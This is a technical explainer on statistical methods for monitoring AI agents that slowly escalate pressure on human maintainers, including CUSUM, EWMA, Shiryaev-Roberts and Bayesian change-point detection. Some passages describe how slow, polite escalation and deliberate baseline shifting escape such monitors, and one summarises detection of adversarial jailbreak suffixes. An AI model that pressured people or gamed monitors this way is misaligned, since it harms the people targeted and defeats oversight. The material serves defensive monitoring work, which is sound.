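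The proof is correct, but it matters only if the average is held to the same limit as a single score. An average of more scores has less random variation, so its limit should be lower. With a limit of 3/√n for an average of n scores, a run of standardised scores of exactly 1.0 crosses the limit at the tenth score, although no single score comes near 3. Corll also claims that a conversation in which every message scores 0.5 gets the same average as one with a single such message among clean ones. But under the paper's own weighting, if only the last of four messages scores 0.5, the average is 0.17, not 0.5. A lower limit for the average could therefore have separated the two conversations, but Corll did not test one.

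In the paper's main test, the new formula caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.20%. The harmless conversations were nearly all real exchanges with ChatGPT, but Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of adversarial prompts, so the pacing of the attacks was the researcher's own. The paper describes separate data for tuning and testing but gives the same conversation counts, recall and false-positive rate for both, which makes the separation doubtful.

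The 90.8% figure excludes two other collections of attacks, one of which builds up gradually in innocuous language. The new formula and the weighted average both detected none of the attacks in either collection, because the messages contained none of the listed phrases. No way of combining scores can help when every score is zero, as would happen if the pressure was polite and the scorer looked only for hostile words.

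The formula would also work poorly for long relationships. The match ratio is an average, so earlier harmless messages lower it. An agent that sends 80 harmless messages and then 20 that each score 0.3 in one category would reach only 0.39 without a bonus. The bonus for rising scores would not apply to the sample history, which rises unevenly and never has three rising scores in a row. The repetition bonus would not apply to a short "any news?" sent seven times, because it excludes messages of fewer than 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Yet an agent that has been equally blunt since the first day could score above 0.7 without any change in its behaviour.

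### Reasons to let a baseline move

Rolling baselines are popular because normal behaviour changes. A maintainer and an agent may grow more direct as they get used to each other, or a project may adopt a terser style of review. A fixed baseline produces false alarms after such shifts. In the table from SAS, an EWMA with a weight of 0.25 averages 503 scores between false alarms when the usual level stays the same, 171 when it moves by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 48 when it moves by half a standard deviation.

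Other fields have the same difficulty. *FluBreaks* (2012), which looked for epidemics in Google searches about flu, used baselines of four and eight weeks and cited evidence that short baselines protect against seasonal changes. *Continuous Implicit Authentication for Mobile Devices based on Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System* (2017) describes a system that checks from behaviour whether a phone is still in its owner's hands. The system's reference includes an EWMA with a weight of 0.2 to follow gradual changes in the owner's habits. Both papers aim mainly to detect abrupt events, such as an epidemic or a theft, and a rolling baseline is much better at detecting those than slow escalation.

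Fitting a trend to past data is another way to allow for harmless change. Noufaily and colleagues found that one English outbreak detector raised far more false alarms on some rising series without a linear trend than with one. But a steady escalation is also a linear trend, so a monitor that fitted one to an agent's recent scores would predict the next increase and treat it as normal.

### Frozen, lagged and shared baselines

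A frozen baseline is taken from an early stretch of the history and stays fixed, so the gap between it and current readings has no ceiling. However, any error in the baseline becomes permanent and distorts the false-alarm rate as much as a real shift of the same size. The early stretch must also be free of pressure. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, used 28-day personal baselines and postponed them until clinicians had confirmed that the patient was stable. To monitor an agent, someone would need to make a similar judgment about its first messages.

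A good baseline cannot make up for a score that tracks the change poorly. Guth and colleagues applied an EWMA to three measures of movement from the phones of 28 patients over about a year. They wanted to detect at least half of the episodes and classify at least 95% of stable days correctly. No measure met both targets, even after they adjusted the EWMA's weight and limit to fit the data.

A frozen baseline can still account for known circumstances. Schreuder and colleagues calculated separate means and standard deviations for weekends and for days with bad events. In their simulations, this gave warnings up to 16 observations earlier without more frequent false alarms. A monitor could likewise use one baseline for routine reviews and another for the week before a release.

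A lagged baseline leaves out the last ℓ scores and averages the w before them. It still moves, and the expected gap becomes b(ℓ + (w + 1)/2). With w = 8 and a rise of b = 0.15 per interaction, the lag would have to be 16 interactions for the expected gap to reach 3. The monitor would then need 24 earlier scores before it could compute a gap, more than the sample history contains. The gap would also still have a ceiling, so a slower rise would go undetected.

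Engineers put a lag, or gap, between the baseline and the current data so that a fault doesn't contaminate its own baseline. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) adds one to an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). In *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, Díaz-Cao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a four-week gap made little difference to most of the 24 detection methods they tested on counts of new virus strains from pig farms. But their baseline covered 157 weeks and their simulated outbreaks lasted two or three, so an outbreak could hardly affect the baseline even without a gap. By contrast, an eight-score baseline in the middle of an escalation consists entirely of raised scores.

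*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* combines a 50-day baseline and a ten-day gap with a filter that corrects suspected outbreaks before they enter the baseline. The filter corrects only values above the detection limits, so a slow rise that stays below those limits would become part of the baseline.

A shared baseline pools scores from many histories, so it is available from the first message and one escalating agent barely moves it. However, it ignores personal style. Suppose agents' usual levels vary as much as a single agent's scores vary between interactions. The pooled standard deviation is then 1.41 times that of one agent, so an EWMA limit of 1.0 pooled standard deviations equals 1.41 of the agent's own. An agent that is usually one of its own standard deviations blunter than average reaches the limit after a rise of only 0.41, while an agent that is usually one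 standard deviation milder can rise by 2.41 first.

Guth and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same patients in which personal limits did no better than established clinical cut-offs. But those cut-offs came from established scales, and no pressure score has comparable ones yet. Shared data may be more useful for tracking changes in a project's norms. A monitor could subtract other agents' average score for the same month, which would remove a shift that affected everyone but leave one agent's escalation visible.

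A monitor can also run a fixed and a moving baseline together. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this to detect attacks on quantum key distribution, a method of sharing encryption keys through quantum signals. Its moving baseline covers 48 time windows and cancels out slow, harmless drift, but an attack that builds up slowly relative to that span can evade it. The fixed baseline is meant to catch such an attack eventually, but it loses some sensitivity because its limits have to allow for harmless drift.

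In an interaction history, alarms from both the fixed and rolling baselines would suggest a sudden change, while an alarm from only the fixed baseline would suggest a gradual change. A person would have to read the messages to tell whether a gradual change was an escalation or two parties growing used to each other, because the scores could not distinguish the two. If the reader found nothing wrong, the monitor could set a new fixed baseline from the recent interactions. It should not do this automatically, because an agent might then raise the baseline on purpose.

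## How does a cumulative sum detect a small, lasting rise?

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) compares scores with a fixed baseline and adds up the excess instead of averaging it. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well. Other statisticians later proved that it is, in one precise sense, the fastest possible.

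### The recursion

After each interaction, the monitor updates a single number:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + z_n − k), with S_0 = 0.

It raises an alarm when S_n reaches h.

Here z_n is the latest standardised score, k is the allowance and h is the alarm threshold. With k = 0.5, a score of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the sum, and a score of 0.2 subtracts 0.3. Before any change, scores average 0, so each interaction lowers the sum by 0.5 on average until it reaches zero. If the mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there, each interaction raises the sum by 0.5 on average.

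In the sample history, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum rises above zero only once in the first ten interactions. The score of 1.1 at interaction 5 lifts it to 0.6, and the next score brings it back down.

| Interaction | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
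| 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at interaction 19, a detection delay of 10. A threshold of 4 would have brought it forward by one interaction.

The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the rise began, so someone investigating the alarm knows where to start reading. The estimate is the first interaction after the sum was last zero. Here that is interaction 11, two later than the true change point, because the first two scores of the escalation were below the allowance.

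The reset to zero keeps a calm past from hiding a new rise. Without it, the allowance would keep lowering the total for as long as the agent behaved well. In the sample history, the total would have fallen to −4.5 by interaction 10 and risen only to 2.5 by interaction 20, with no alarm. After a hundred calm interactions it would have been about −50, and the agent could have escalated for a very long time before the total turned positive. With the reset, the sum always equals this unrestricted total minus its lowest value so far. At interaction 20 that is 2.5 − (−4.5) = 7.0, and the same rise would give 7.0 after a calm period of any length.

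### Why half the shift is the right allowance

The recursion is also a running likelihood ratio. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of one score is δz − δ²/2, or δ(z − δ/2). Adding these ratios with a reset at zero gives

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + δ(z_n − δ/2)).

Dividing by δ turns this into Page's recursion with k = δ/2. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, and 0.25 suits one of half a standard deviation. A common default is 0.5 (Bourazas, *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides, 2026).

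With δ = 1, S_n and W_n are equal, so the sum of 5.8 at interaction 19 is a log-likelihood ratio. The scores since interaction 11 are e^5.8, or about 330, times as probable if the mean has risen by one standard deviation as if nothing has changed. This ratio overstates the evidence against the agent because the CUSUM always uses the starting point that makes the ratio largest. At interaction 14, for example, the sum is 1.0, but an analyst who knew the true change point would have calculated only 0.5. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for this overstatement.

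### Average run lengths and delays

The right alarm threshold depends on how often false alarms are acceptable. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates average run lengths for independent, normally distributed scores by solving integral equations numerically. The values below are interpolated from its results for a shift of one standard deviation and apply to a CUSUM that detects only rises. Each delay is the average number of scores after the change, up to and including the one that triggers the alarm.

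| Threshold (k = 0.5) | Average run length, rises only | Average run length, rises and falls | Scores needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 4 | about 335 | about 168 | about 8 |
| h = 5 | about 930 | about 465 | about 10 |

Quality-control charts often run a second sum that watches for falls. Either sum can then raise a false alarm, so the average run length halves. For h = 5, a published figure of 930 is the one-sided value and 465 is the two-sided value. Software such as JMP computes the two-sided value from the two one-sided values (*Statistical Details for Average Run Length*, 2026). The one-sided values apply to a monitor for rising pressure because it doesn't need to raise an alarm when an agent becomes gentler.

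A limit of 3 on single scores takes about 44 scores to detect the same shift, while the CUSUM with h = 5 takes 10 and raises false alarms less often. With the CUSUM, just under 10% of unchanged histories would have a false alarm in their first hundred interactions, compared with 13% for the single-score limit. A monitor that watches many histories would still need a higher threshold.

A CUSUM performs only slightly better than a good moving average. An EWMA with a weight of 0.25 performs about as well as a two-sided CUSUM, and one with a weight of 0.2 also raised an alarm at interaction 19 of the sample history. Using a fixed baseline, as both methods do, matters more than which of the two is used.

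A CUSUM also does not replace the limit on single scores. If the sum starts at zero, a single message would need a score of 5.5 to trigger an alarm. A message five standard deviations above the baseline would leave the sum at 4.5, and two or three calm messages would then bring it well below the threshold.

The xz campaign left a short record, so its messages would need high average scores to trigger an alarm at these settings. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a run of m messages can trigger an alarm only if its average score is at least 0.5 + 5/m. If one person wrote all eight messages, some run of them would have to average at least 1.1 standard deviations above the baseline. An alarm by 7 June, when the fifth message arrived, would require an average of at least 1.5. If Ens was a separate person, his two messages would have to average at least 3.0.

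### Choosing the settings

A common way to choose k and h, described by SAS, is to fix two average run lengths, one for an unchanged process and one for a shift of a given size. R packages such as Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) do the calculation.

The table below compares three allowances, each with the threshold that gives an average run length of about 930. (Most of the values come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Moustakides and colleagues call fairly accurate for small shifts.)

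| k | h | Scores to detect a shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Alarm in the sample history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 30 | 12 | 5 | Interaction 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 38 | 10 | 4 | Interaction 19 |
| 1 | 2.6 | about 75 | 14 | 3 | Interaction 20 |

Each allowance, k, gives the fastest detection for the size of shift it suits. Setting k too low delays detection of a large shift by only a score or two, but setting it too high can double the delay for a small one. A monitor meant mainly to catch slow pressure should therefore lean towards smaller values.

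Errors in the baseline matter more than a poor choice of k. A baseline estimated from 25 interactions is typically off by a fifth of a standard deviation. If it is too low by that much, an unchanged agent's scores average 0.2 instead of 0, and the average run length at k = 0.5 and h = 5 drops from 930 to about 200. If it is too high by the same amount, false alarms become very rare, but a shift of one standard deviation takes about 15 scores to detect instead of 10. The run length of 930 is therefore unreliable for an agent whose baseline was estimated from a few dozen interactions.

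Clustering also makes false alarms more frequent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the average run length is well below 100, roughly calculated. The published tables can't be used to set the threshold in that case, so it has to come from real histories in which the average score stayed the same.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden was the first to prove that the CUSUM is hard to improve on. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes the argument. Lorden considered every detector whose average run length is at least γ and judged each by its worst case, which is the largest expected delay over all possible change points and all scores that could have come before the change.

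The CUSUM never goes below zero, so it has the furthest to rise when it is at zero as the change begins. Its average detection delay is longest in that case. The delays of 8 and 10 scores above are therefore already worst-case averages.

Lorden's proof treats the CUSUM as a collection of tests, with a new one starting at every interaction. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and stops if the total reaches log γ. The CUSUM raises its alarm when any of the tests first stops. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping, and Lorden showed that the CUSUM then takes at least γ interactions on average to raise a false alarm. He also showed that, as γ grows, the proportion by which any detector with the same false-alarm limit could shorten the CUSUM's worst-case delay shrinks to zero.

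In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay is exactly the shortest possible for every γ above 1, not only for large γ.

Both results assume that scores are independent and that they switch suddenly from one known distribution to another at the change point. Real interaction histories violate all of these assumptions. Hostile messages cluster, the baseline is an estimate, nobody knows in advance how far an agent will escalate, and a gradual rise never settles at a single new level. The theorems are a good reason to try a CUSUM first, but they do not guarantee its performance on an agent that escalates slowly.

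Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result by Moustakides that Lorden's worst case corresponds to an adversary who sees the scores and times the change to make detection as slow as possible. Even an agent that knew its own running total therefore could not delay detection of a sudden shift beyond the worst-case delay by choosing when to start it. The result does not cover an agent that also chooses how steeply to escalate.

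Lorden also dealt with a shift of unknown size. His method tries every starting point and, for each one, the size of shift that best fits the scores. For large γ, it detects the shift about as quickly as a CUSUM designed for the true size. It has no simple recursion, so the monitor has to keep the old scores, which is easy for a relationship of a few hundred messages. On the sample history it gains almost nothing. At interaction 19 the best fit is a shift of 1.3 standard deviations that began at interaction 13, with a log-likelihood ratio of 6.05 compared with the CUSUM's 5.8. It also needs a higher threshold for the same average run length because it searches over more possibilities.

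### The delay formula

Lorden's lower limit on the delay gives a useful rule of thumb for a sudden shift:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of a single score after the change. It measures how much evidence each new score contributes. For normally distributed scores whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. (The earlier figure of 0.0036 per turn for rare yes-or-no flags was also a Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

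Under the formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay, because D depends on the square of the shift. The next table compares the formula's delays with those that Moustakides and colleagues calculated for an average run length of about 1,000, with k set to half the shift each time.

| Shift, in standard deviations | D | Delay by the formula | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
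| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,382 | 243 |

The formula overestimates the detection delay in every row, by a factor of more than five for the smallest shift. It becomes accurate only when the average run length is very large for the given shift.

The formula is much better at predicting how much delay a stricter threshold adds. Doubling the average run length should add log(2)/D scores to the delay, which is 1.4 for a shift of one standard deviation and 5.5 for a shift of half that size. The calculated delays increase by the same amounts when the run length goes from 5,000 to 10,000. Reducing false alarms therefore adds little delay if the shift is large. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the same doubling adds more than 120 scores, which is longer than many working relationships last.

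### The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure

The CUSUM's main rival uses the same likelihood ratios but adds the evidence for all possible starting points, where the CUSUM keeps only the best one. If Λ_n is the likelihood ratio of the latest score (e^(z_n − 0.5) for a shift of one standard deviation), the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1})Λ_n, with R_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when R_n reaches a threshold. This procedure is the best one when the change comes in the distant future and the monitor restarts after each of many earlier false alarms. These conditions may describe an agent in long service better than Lorden's worst case does.

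Shiryaev-Roberts and the CUSUM differ little in practice. With an average run length of about 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, Moustakides and colleagues put the average delay for a distant change at 9.6 scores for Shiryaev-Roberts and 9.8 for the CUSUM. In the worst case, the CUSUM is faster, with a delay of 10.3 scores against 11.1. The gaps widen for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Shiryaev-Roberts then takes 194 scores to the CUSUM's 206 for a distant change, and 298 to the CUSUM's 243 in the worst case. On the sample history, a Shiryaev-Roberts threshold of about 520 gives the same average run length as the CUSUM with h = 5. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic rises from 376 at interaction 18 to 1,869 at interaction 19, so both methods raise the alarm at interaction 19.

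### A CUSUM inside a single prompt

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies Page's recursion to language models, but over the tokens of one prompt rather than over a relationship. It aims to detect adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. Early suffixes looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Newer algorithms write fluent suffixes that pass such filters.

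The detector uses entropy instead. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when those probabilities are spread over many options. Alshaalan and Rodrigues took their baseline from the operator's fixed instructions, which come before the user's text. They calculated the median entropy over those instructions and estimated the spread from the typical distance to the median. They then used both values to standardise the entropy of each user token, and ran a one-sided CUSUM over the results.

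They tested the CUSUM on six open-weight models, using 1,012 attacks from five families of algorithm and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole prompt was no better than guessing at telling the two apart. The stronger baseline was windowed perplexity, the highest average surprise in any window of a set length. They tried lengths from 1 to 20 tokens and compared the CUSUM with the best one for each model.

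The CUSUM had the higher F1 score on all six models, but the margin ranged from 0.08 on LLaMA-2-7B (0.82 against 0.74) to 0.001 on Vicuna-7B. It scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt more often than the other method on four models, equally often on one, and less often on Vicuna-7B (0.82 against 0.85).

A further test on LLaMA-2-7B separated the effect of accumulation from that of entropy. The CUSUM scored 0.82 when applied to each token's entropy, and a limit on single tokens scored 0.70. When applied to each token's surprise, the quantity behind perplexity, they scored 0.87 and 0.73. Accumulation therefore accounts for most of the gain, and entropy was the weaker signal. This result is the most relevant to a pressure monitor because it compares cumulative sums with single-score limits on identical data.

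The CUSUM also located the attacks well. Of the LLaMA-2-7B prompts that triggered an alarm, 79.6% were attacks in which every alarm fell inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless prompts. It never raised an alarm before a suffix began. For windowed perplexity, the share with alarms only inside the suffix was 17% to 46%.

The CUSUM's advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, average F1 scores were 0.45 to 0.49 for the CUSUM and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Some of the fall from 0.8 occurred because harmless prompts far outnumbered the attacks of a single family in this test. They don't claim that the method is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

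Their main results use an allowance of k = 0, which would not work for an interaction history. Raising k to 0.5 lowered the F1 score on every model, and on both Vicuna models the CUSUM then scored below windowed perplexity. But with k = 0 nothing pulls the sum down when behaviour is normal, so it drifts upward by chance. This does little harm within a prompt, because the prompt soon ends and the sum restarts from zero for the next one. In a relationship with no fixed end, k = 0 and h = 5 would give a false alarm about every 38 interactions. Raising h to about 29 would restore the average run length of 930, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 30 scores instead of 10.

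Adversarial suffixes are also easier to detect than slow pressure. The attacker appends the suffix to a finished request, so it begins at a definite token and the change is nearly as sudden as the theory assumes. Every token supplies a measurement, and even a short prompt contains more tokens than the xz campaign had messages. The operator wrote the baseline text and knows that it contains no attack, whereas Kumar's first message was already a complaint. The researchers also had hundreds of labelled attacks for setting the threshold. When an agent presses a maintainer over several weeks, there may be only a dozen scores from a judge that makes mistakes, with no clear point where the pressure starts, while the project's own tone also shifts.

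Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the CUSUM to decide which prompts to pass to LLaMA Guard, a separate and much slower safety classifier. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, about 4% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the classifier at the most favourable threshold, with an F1 score of 0.82 compared with 0.81 when the classifier checked every prompt. This part of the design could apply more directly to a pressure monitor, which could run a CUSUM on scores that take little compute and call in a stronger model or a person only when the sum has risen. Pressure that those scores missed would never reach the second check.

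## What does Bayesian change-point detection add?

Bayesian change-point detection uses the same scores as a cumulative sum to estimate the probability that the agent's behaviour has changed, along with a range of likely starting points. Readers who don't know the methods will find this easier to interpret than a cumulative sum of 5.8, but someone has to estimate in advance how often such changes happen.

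### Shiryaev's running probability

The simplest Bayesian model comes from the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. As Veeravalli and Banerjee describe it, scores follow the baseline at first. At each interaction, they have a fixed probability r, called the change rate, of switching permanently to a second, known distribution, so the average wait for a change is 1/r interactions.

Let p be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has already happened. Before the next score arrives, the probability of a change rises to p + (1 − p)r, and the probability of no change falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of the new score gives the update:

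new odds = (old odds + r)/(1 − r) × likelihood ratio.

The odds, p/(1 − p), start at zero. For an assumed shift of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio of a score z is e^(z − 0.5).

With r = 0.02, the odds after interaction 16 of the sample history are 1.24. Adding 0.02 and dividing by 0.98 gives 1.28. The next score is 1.6, which has a likelihood ratio of e^1.1, or 3.0, so the new odds are 3.86 and the probability is 3.86/4.86 = 0.79. The table also gives the results for a change rate ten times lower.

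| Interaction | Probability of a change, r = 0.02 | Probability of a change, r = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when the probability reaches a threshold. If the model is right, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. The threshold also has a direct meaning, because an alarm at a probability of 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of being false. In practice the chance is lower, since the probability usually jumps past the threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee give simulated results for a shift of one standard deviation and r = 0.01:

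| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Simulated false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 12% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 19 |

If the change rate is correct, these percentages are the chance that the alarm in a given history comes before the change, however long the history runs.

### Choosing the change rate

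A change rate of 0.02 per interaction implies a 33% chance that an agent changes within its first 20 interactions, and a rate of 0.002 implies 4%. There appear to be no published figures for how often AI agents begin to put pressure on people. An operator could count changes in old histories, but the estimate would be rough. For example, if reviewers found four changes in 2,000 interactions, the best estimate would be 0.002, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.0005 and 0.005.

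The change rate r has much less effect on when the alarm is raised if the operator sets the threshold by average run length. Dividing the odds by r gives almost the same number whatever the rate, and as r approaches zero it becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. An average run length of about 930 requires a probability threshold of roughly 0.91 with r = 0.02, but only about 0.51 with r = 0.002. With these thresholds, both versions raise the alarm at interaction 19 of the sample history, as the cumulative sum did. The change rate therefore matters most when someone acts on the probability itself.

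Shiryaev's model also assumes that every agent changes eventually, which is unfair to agents that never would. If only one agent in ten ever escalates, and those that do have a change rate of 0.02, the probability at interaction 19 falls from 0.98 to 0.76. A reviewer who saw 0.98 would probably consider the case settled, although both figures come from the same scores.

A high change rate, r, can produce an alarm without evidence of a change. Each interaction raises the log odds of a change by about r because time has passed, while an unchanged agent's score lowers them by δ²/2 on average, where δ is the assumed shift. If r = 0.02 and the assumed shift is less than about 0.2 standard deviations, the first effect is larger, so an agent that never changed would eventually trigger an alarm if it kept writing. A monitor for very small shifts therefore needs a very low change rate and a very long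 history.

### The algorithm of Adams and MacKay

Shiryaev's model allows one change, of a known size, from a known baseline. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removed all three restrictions. Its algorithm divides a history into stretches, each with its own mean, and allows any number of changes. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu published similar work the same year. *BLAST* (2025) adapts the algorithm to streams of images.

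The central quantity is the run length, the number of scores since the last change. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with the count and sum of the scores in that run. When a new score arrives, it takes five steps:

1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new score is, given the earlier scores in that run. This is the predictive distribution.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by that value and by 1 − r. The results are the growth probabilities, for runs that continue and become one score longer.
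3. Multiply each run length's probability by the same predictive value and by r, and add up the results. This is the change probability, which goes to a run length of zero.
4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Add the new score to the count and sum of every run that continues.

(Adams and MacKay call the change rate the hazard and let it vary with the run length. In their experiments it was constant.)

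Suppose the scores in a run have a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of a new run is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After j scores with sum S, the predictive distribution of the next score is normal with mean S/(j + 1) and variance 1 + 1/(j + 1). In the sample history, the first eight scores sum to zero, so the predictive distribution for a run of eight has mean 0 and variance 1.11. For a run that is just starting, it has mean 0 and variance 2, because there are no scores yet from which to estimate the run's mean.

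For brevity, this example allows only two run lengths after interaction 8: eight, with probability 0.98, and zero, with probability 0.02. The next score is a made-up 2.5, and r is 0.02.

| Run length before | Probability before | Predictive density of 2.5 | Growth probability, before dividing | Run length after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.0227 | 0.98 × 0.0227 × 0.98 = 0.0218 | 9 | 0.93 |
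| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0591 | 0.02 × 0.0591 × 0.98 = 0.0012 | 1 | 0.05 |

The change probability is (0.98 × 0.0227 + 0.02 × 0.0591) × 0.02, or 0.0005, and the three results total 0.0235. Dividing by this total gives a run length of zero a probability of 0.02. The probability that the score of 2.5 began a new run has risen from 2% to 5%. If the next score is also 2.5, the probability that the first 2.5 began a new run rises to 20%.

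When the change rate is a constant r, the probability of a run length of zero equals r whatever the scores are. This is because, in this version of the algorithm, a run length of zero means that the next score will start a new run, and that score has not been seen yet. A monitor that watched only this probability would never raise an alarm, so a monitor has to add up the probabilities of the short run lengths above zero.

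The list of run lengths grows by one with every score, so the work per score grows too. Adams and MacKay suggest pruning the list by discarding unlikely run lengths at its end once their combined probability is below a small limit such as 0.0001. Others keep a fixed number of the most likely run lengths, such as 50. Pruning matters for the 4,050 drilling measurements that Adams and MacKay analysed, but a history of a few hundred messages is short enough to process without it.

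After all 20 interactions in the sample history, with r = 0.02 and the same settings, the algorithm puts the probability that at least one change has affected the scores at 0.57, compared with 0.99 for Shiryaev's model. Much of the difference arises because the algorithm has to estimate its baseline, the mean of the first run, from the scores. It can therefore treat all 20 scores as one run with a mean of about 0.6. If the monitor fixes the first run's mean at 0, the probability rises to about 0.95. For a short relationship, a trustworthy baseline is therefore more useful than being able to estimate everything from the data.

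### What a reviewer gets

A probability helps to decide which cases to read first, and the likely onset helps to decide where to start reading. At interaction 19, assuming that a change has happened, Shiryaev's model with r = 0.02 gives these probabilities for when it began:

| Onset | Probability |
|---|---|
| Interactions 1 to 8 | 14% |
| Interaction 9 (the true change point) | 11% |
| Interaction 10 | 12% |
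| Interaction 11 | 18% |
| Interaction 12 | 12% |
| Interaction 13 | 15% |
| Interactions 14 to 19 | 18% |

The most likely starting point is interaction 11, which matches the cumulative sum's estimate, but the true start is probably a different interaction. The spread of probabilities is more useful than the peak because it suggests beginning at interaction 9 or a little earlier. If the messages have dates, the same probabilities apply to the dates.

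Adams and MacKay's algorithm estimates the probability that the pattern of scores has changed, not the probability that the agent is misbehaving. The change could be a fall in pressure, so a monitor also has to compare the new run's mean with the baseline before raising an alarm. The change may also leave the mean unaffected. In one of their examples, on daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, the mean stays at zero and only the spread changes. A similar model could detect an agent that begins to alternate between flattery and threats while its average score stays the same.

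Both models also treat scores within a stretch as independent, so clusters of hostile messages make the probability of a change too high. Before showing reviewers a figure such as 0.98, an operator should check against labelled histories whether about 98% of the cases given that figure had changed.

### When one message looks like a change

The algorithm compares how well a score fits the current run with how well it would fit a new run. A new run has no settled mean, so it allows a wider range of scores, and an extreme score nearly always fits it better. In the worked update, replacing the score of 2.5 with a score of 5 raises the probability of a new run to 68%. If the next score is a calm 0, the probability that a run began with the outlier falls to about 20%, so waiting for a second message prevents many false alarms. Waiting helps less when extreme scores are common.

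Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, tested the standard method on the drilling measurements, keeping the brief disturbances that most earlier studies had removed. When they declared a change every time a new run became the most likely explanation, the method found 145 changes, more than 90% of them false. A less sensitive rule, which chose the most probable way to divide the whole series, still mistook eight outliers for changes, and more than 40% of the changes it found were false.

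Knoblauch and colleagues found that assuming noise with heavier tails hardly helps with outliers. Heavier tails make an outlier more probable under the current run, but also under a new one, and the decision depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. In standard Bayesian updating, an observation's influence keeps growing as it moves away from the model's prediction, so they changed the update to make the influence grow at first and then shrink, which leaves a very extreme value with little effect. They proved that, with suitable settings, a single outlier can never make a change the more probable explanation. On the drilling data, their version mistook no outliers for changes.

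The drawback was longer computing time, which Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch cut to about a tenth in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023). They tested their version on ten simulated series of 600 values, each with six changes and 2% outliers. About 91% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 60% for the standard method, and it found 88% of the real changes, compared with 83%. Its average delay was 1.6 values, compared with 1.1 for the standard method. Ten series are too few to rule out a small delay caused by robustness, although they conclude that there is none. They also set one of the method's parameters using the full data set, which a live monitor could not do, but they report that the results were not very sensitive to that parameter.

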